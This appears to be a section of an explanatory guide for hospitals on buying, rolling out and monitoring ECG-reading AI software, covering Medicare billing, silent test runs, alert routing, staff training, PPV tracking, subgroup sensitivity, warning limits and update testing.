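Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, already pays for this kind of analysis. The 2026 rate for hospital outpatients is about $136 per assessment, according to an announcement by the vendor HeartSciences reported by Hodson (2026). ACR, the US radiologists' society, lists the payment group's exact rate as $135.93. The group also includes 3D-printed models of patients' anatomy, because Medicare groups outpatient services largely by what they cost to provide. The rates took effect on 1 January, according to HFMA's *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary* (2025).

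The payment rate does not depend on evidence of better outcomes. Tempus, which sells a neural network that detects low ejection fraction from ECGs, notes that the billing codes are in Category III, a set of temporary codes for new technology.

Medicare pays for each assessment, whether or not a doctor acts on the result. If it paid $136 for every ECG in a programme with EAGLE's results, it would spend about $27,000 on software for each extra diagnosis, not including the cost of echocardiograms. Thao and colleagues had assumed a price of $50 per ECG. Hospitals also receive the same payment for analysing the ECGs of low-risk patients, among whom most flags are false.

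### From purchase to first alert

A hospital should start by writing down a claim that specifies the patients, the condition, who receives the result and what they do next. It will need this claim to decide later which alerts were correct. The FDA's narrower clearances are a good model. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) describes a Tempus product that detects high blood pressure in the lungs' arteries. It is for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known history of the disease. For a heart-attack alert, the claim might be that the software flags a probable blocked artery on the first ECG of adults with chest pain, and that the cardiologist on duty looks at the tracing within 10 minutes.

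The next step is a silent run on the hospital's own ECGs. With 300 alerts, the hospital can measure a PPV near 60% to within about 6 points. The run also shows what share of ECGs the software rejects, which was almost a third at Montefiore.

If the software gives a score, the hospital can set the alert threshold based on how many alerts staff can answer and how many cases would be missed as a result. It should check that threshold on later ECGs. EchoNext gives only a yes-or-no notification, so a hospital can't adjust its threshold but can still choose whose ECGs the software analyses.

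Each alert needs a named recipient, a time limit and a second person to contact if the first doesn't respond. A heart-attack alert should reach the front-line doctor and the cardiologist immediately, as in ARISE. An alert for low ejection fraction can take longer but should reach whoever ordered the ECG during the patient's visit.

Training has to go further than the makers' user tests. All 16 people in Viz HCM's test understood that they should not rely on it for a diagnosis, and none of the 15 people in EchoNext's test made an error. But people in a short test know that someone is watching, and the residents who followed wrong readings in experiments also knew that computers make mistakes. Hospital training should include examples of the software's false alarms and missed cases, along with the PPV from the silent run. It should take place just before the alerts start, because EAGLE's clinicians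 had forgotten their training by the time of the first alert.

If every department goes live on the same day, the hospital can only compare results before and after, which was a weakness of the Scottish study of implanted recorders. A group with six emergency departments could turn on alerts in two of them every three months, in random order, and keep the software silent in the rest. In this stepped-wedge design, some departments would have alerts while others did not, so a busy winter would affect both groups. A hospital with one department could alternate days with and without alerts, as in Busan, though what doctors learn from the alerts may affect their decisions on days without them.

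Staff who use the software on their own can spoil the comparison, because the hospital can't count alerts it doesn't receive. Anyone can download the PMcardio app, and Pathway Labs offers EchoNext through OpenEvidence, an AI platform that the company says over half of US clinicians regularly use.

### What to track

Suppose the software reads 5,000 ECGs a month and raises 50 alerts, 30 of them correct. Three quite different changes would each cut the PPV from 60% to 43%:

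| Change | ECGs | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts per 1,000 ECGs | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60% |
| New ECG machines double the false alarms | 5,000 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 43% |
| The hospital adds 5,000 ECGs from healthy people | 10,000 | 30 | 40 | 7 | 43% |
| The software misses half the cases it used to find | 5,000 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 43% |

Faulty machines raise the alert rate, so the hospital can detect them by monitoring it. But the rate falls both when more healthy people are tested and when the system becomes less sensitive, so the hospital also has to look for missed cases.

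PPV can even rise while the software gets worse. The Mayo network missed most cases in the two Russian cities but also raised far fewer false alarms there than at Mayo. If 7% of patients had the condition in both places, the PPV would be 31% at Mayo and 44% in Russia. The problem would show up in the alert rate, which would fall from 19% of patients to 4%.

To find cases the software missed, a reviewer has to start from patients rather than alerts. Each month, the reviewer could list everyone whose angiogram showed a blocked artery and check whether the software had flagged their first ECG. If a hospital had 80 such patients a year and the software flagged 95% of them, there would be about four misses. That is too few to calculate a useful miss rate, but reading the four cases may reveal a shared cause, such as the same ECG machine.

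The override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians reject. At a PPV of 60%, it should be about 40%, or 20 of every 50 alerts. Clinicians who reject only 5 of 50 have accepted at least 15 false alerts, and those who reject 40 have dismissed at least 20 correct ones.

When software predicts an outcome that doctors can prevent, its PPV may fall because they are preventing it. In the Taiwanese mortality trial, the network's PPV was lower with alerts than without because fewer flagged patients died. A monitoring team without a comparison group might have concluded that the network was getting worse.

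### Results by patient group

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance in one group. Viz HCM detected hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in 75.0% of the men who had it and 61.2% of the women, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 100. Its AUROC was slightly higher in women (0.979 against 0.971), so it separated women with and without the disease just as well, but too many women with the disease scored below the threshold. A lower threshold for women would probably have narrowed the gap and caused a few more false alarms.

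A system's accuracy is harder to measure in smaller groups. Only 31 Black patients in the test had the disease, and the system's sensitivity for them was 64.5%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 79%. Measuring sensitivity to within 10 points takes nearly 90 patients with the disease in each group, so most hospitals would have to pool their results. Pathwai had plenty of patients for such comparisons. It reports that EchoNext met its criteria across age, sex, race and ECG machine, but it published no figures for these groups, so a buyer should ask for them.

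Hospitals should compare sensitivity between groups as well as PPV, which also depends on how common the disease is in each group.

### Setting a warning limit

Monthly figures vary by chance, so a hospital should decide in advance how large a fall deserves attention. With 50 alerts a month and a true PPV of 60%, the hospital would expect 30 correct alerts. The standard deviation, which measures the usual chance variation, is √(50 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.5 alerts.

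Chance alone would produce 23 or fewer correct alerts out of 50 (46%) in about 3% of months, and 19 or fewer (38%) in about one month in 700. A hospital could reasonably review the cases when 23 or fewer alerts are correct, and pause the alerts at 19 or fewer unless someone can explain the fall. If it applied the 3% limit to ten separate measures, it would get a false warning roughly every three months, so one such warning is a poor reason to switch a system off.

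The monthly limit is slow to detect a moderate decline. If the PPV dropped to 50%, only a third of months would have 23 or fewer correct alerts. Combining three months helps, because with an unchanged PPV, 78 or fewer of 150 alerts (52%) would be correct only about 3% of the time. A quarterly check with this limit would detect the drop to 50% about 70% of the time. Three monthly checks would together detect it about as often, but with three times as many false warnings.

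### Updates and new patients

The hospital should retest the system before any change it knows about in advance, such as a new software version, new ECG machines or another clinic starting to send its ECGs.

EchoNext and Queen of Hearts are both locked, which means their networks don't keep learning from the patients they analyse and change only when their manufacturers release a new version. The FDA's letter to Pathwai refers the company to guidance on which changes need a new 510(k). Pathwai must review, approve and document design changes even when they don't need a new 510(k). These rules don't guarantee that a hospital will hear about a change, so its purchase contract should require notice.

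A company can also agree on future updates with the FDA in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out which changes the company may make, how it will test them and what limits the results must meet. Updates within those limits need no new submission. *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform* (Hodson, 2026) describes a plan that the FDA approved for software that measures the heart on MRI scans. These plans let companies correct weaknesses sooner, but the company does the testing, and its test patients may differ from the hospital's patients.

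A hospital can test a new version with little work if it has kept the ECGs and confirmed diagnoses from its silent run. It can run both versions on, say, 10,000 stored ECGs and review only those on which they disagree, because the others don't affect which version is more accurate. If the versions disagree on 60 ECGs and the new one is right on 40, it is probably better, since two equally good versions would split at least that unevenly only about one time in 70. New machines or a new group of patients need another silent run, because the stored ECGs can't represent them.

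### Adverse-event reports

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. Reporting works best for events that someone notices and blames on the device, such as an outage or an alert sent to the wrong patient's doctor.

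Most errors by ECG software do not lead to incident reports. When the software misses a blocked artery, no alert appears, and the doctor may never learn that it read the ECG. An unnecessary echocardiogram costs money but does not injure the patient. Lower sensitivity in women becomes apparent only when many cases are analyzed together. The reports also don't include how often the software was used, so three reports could come from a thousand uses or ten million.

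Doctors may not trace even a serious injury to the software. Researchers found the false diagnoses in Kronoberg by rereading the ECGs. If one of the patients who started anticoagulants had bled, the doctor would probably have reported the bleeding as a side effect of the drug.
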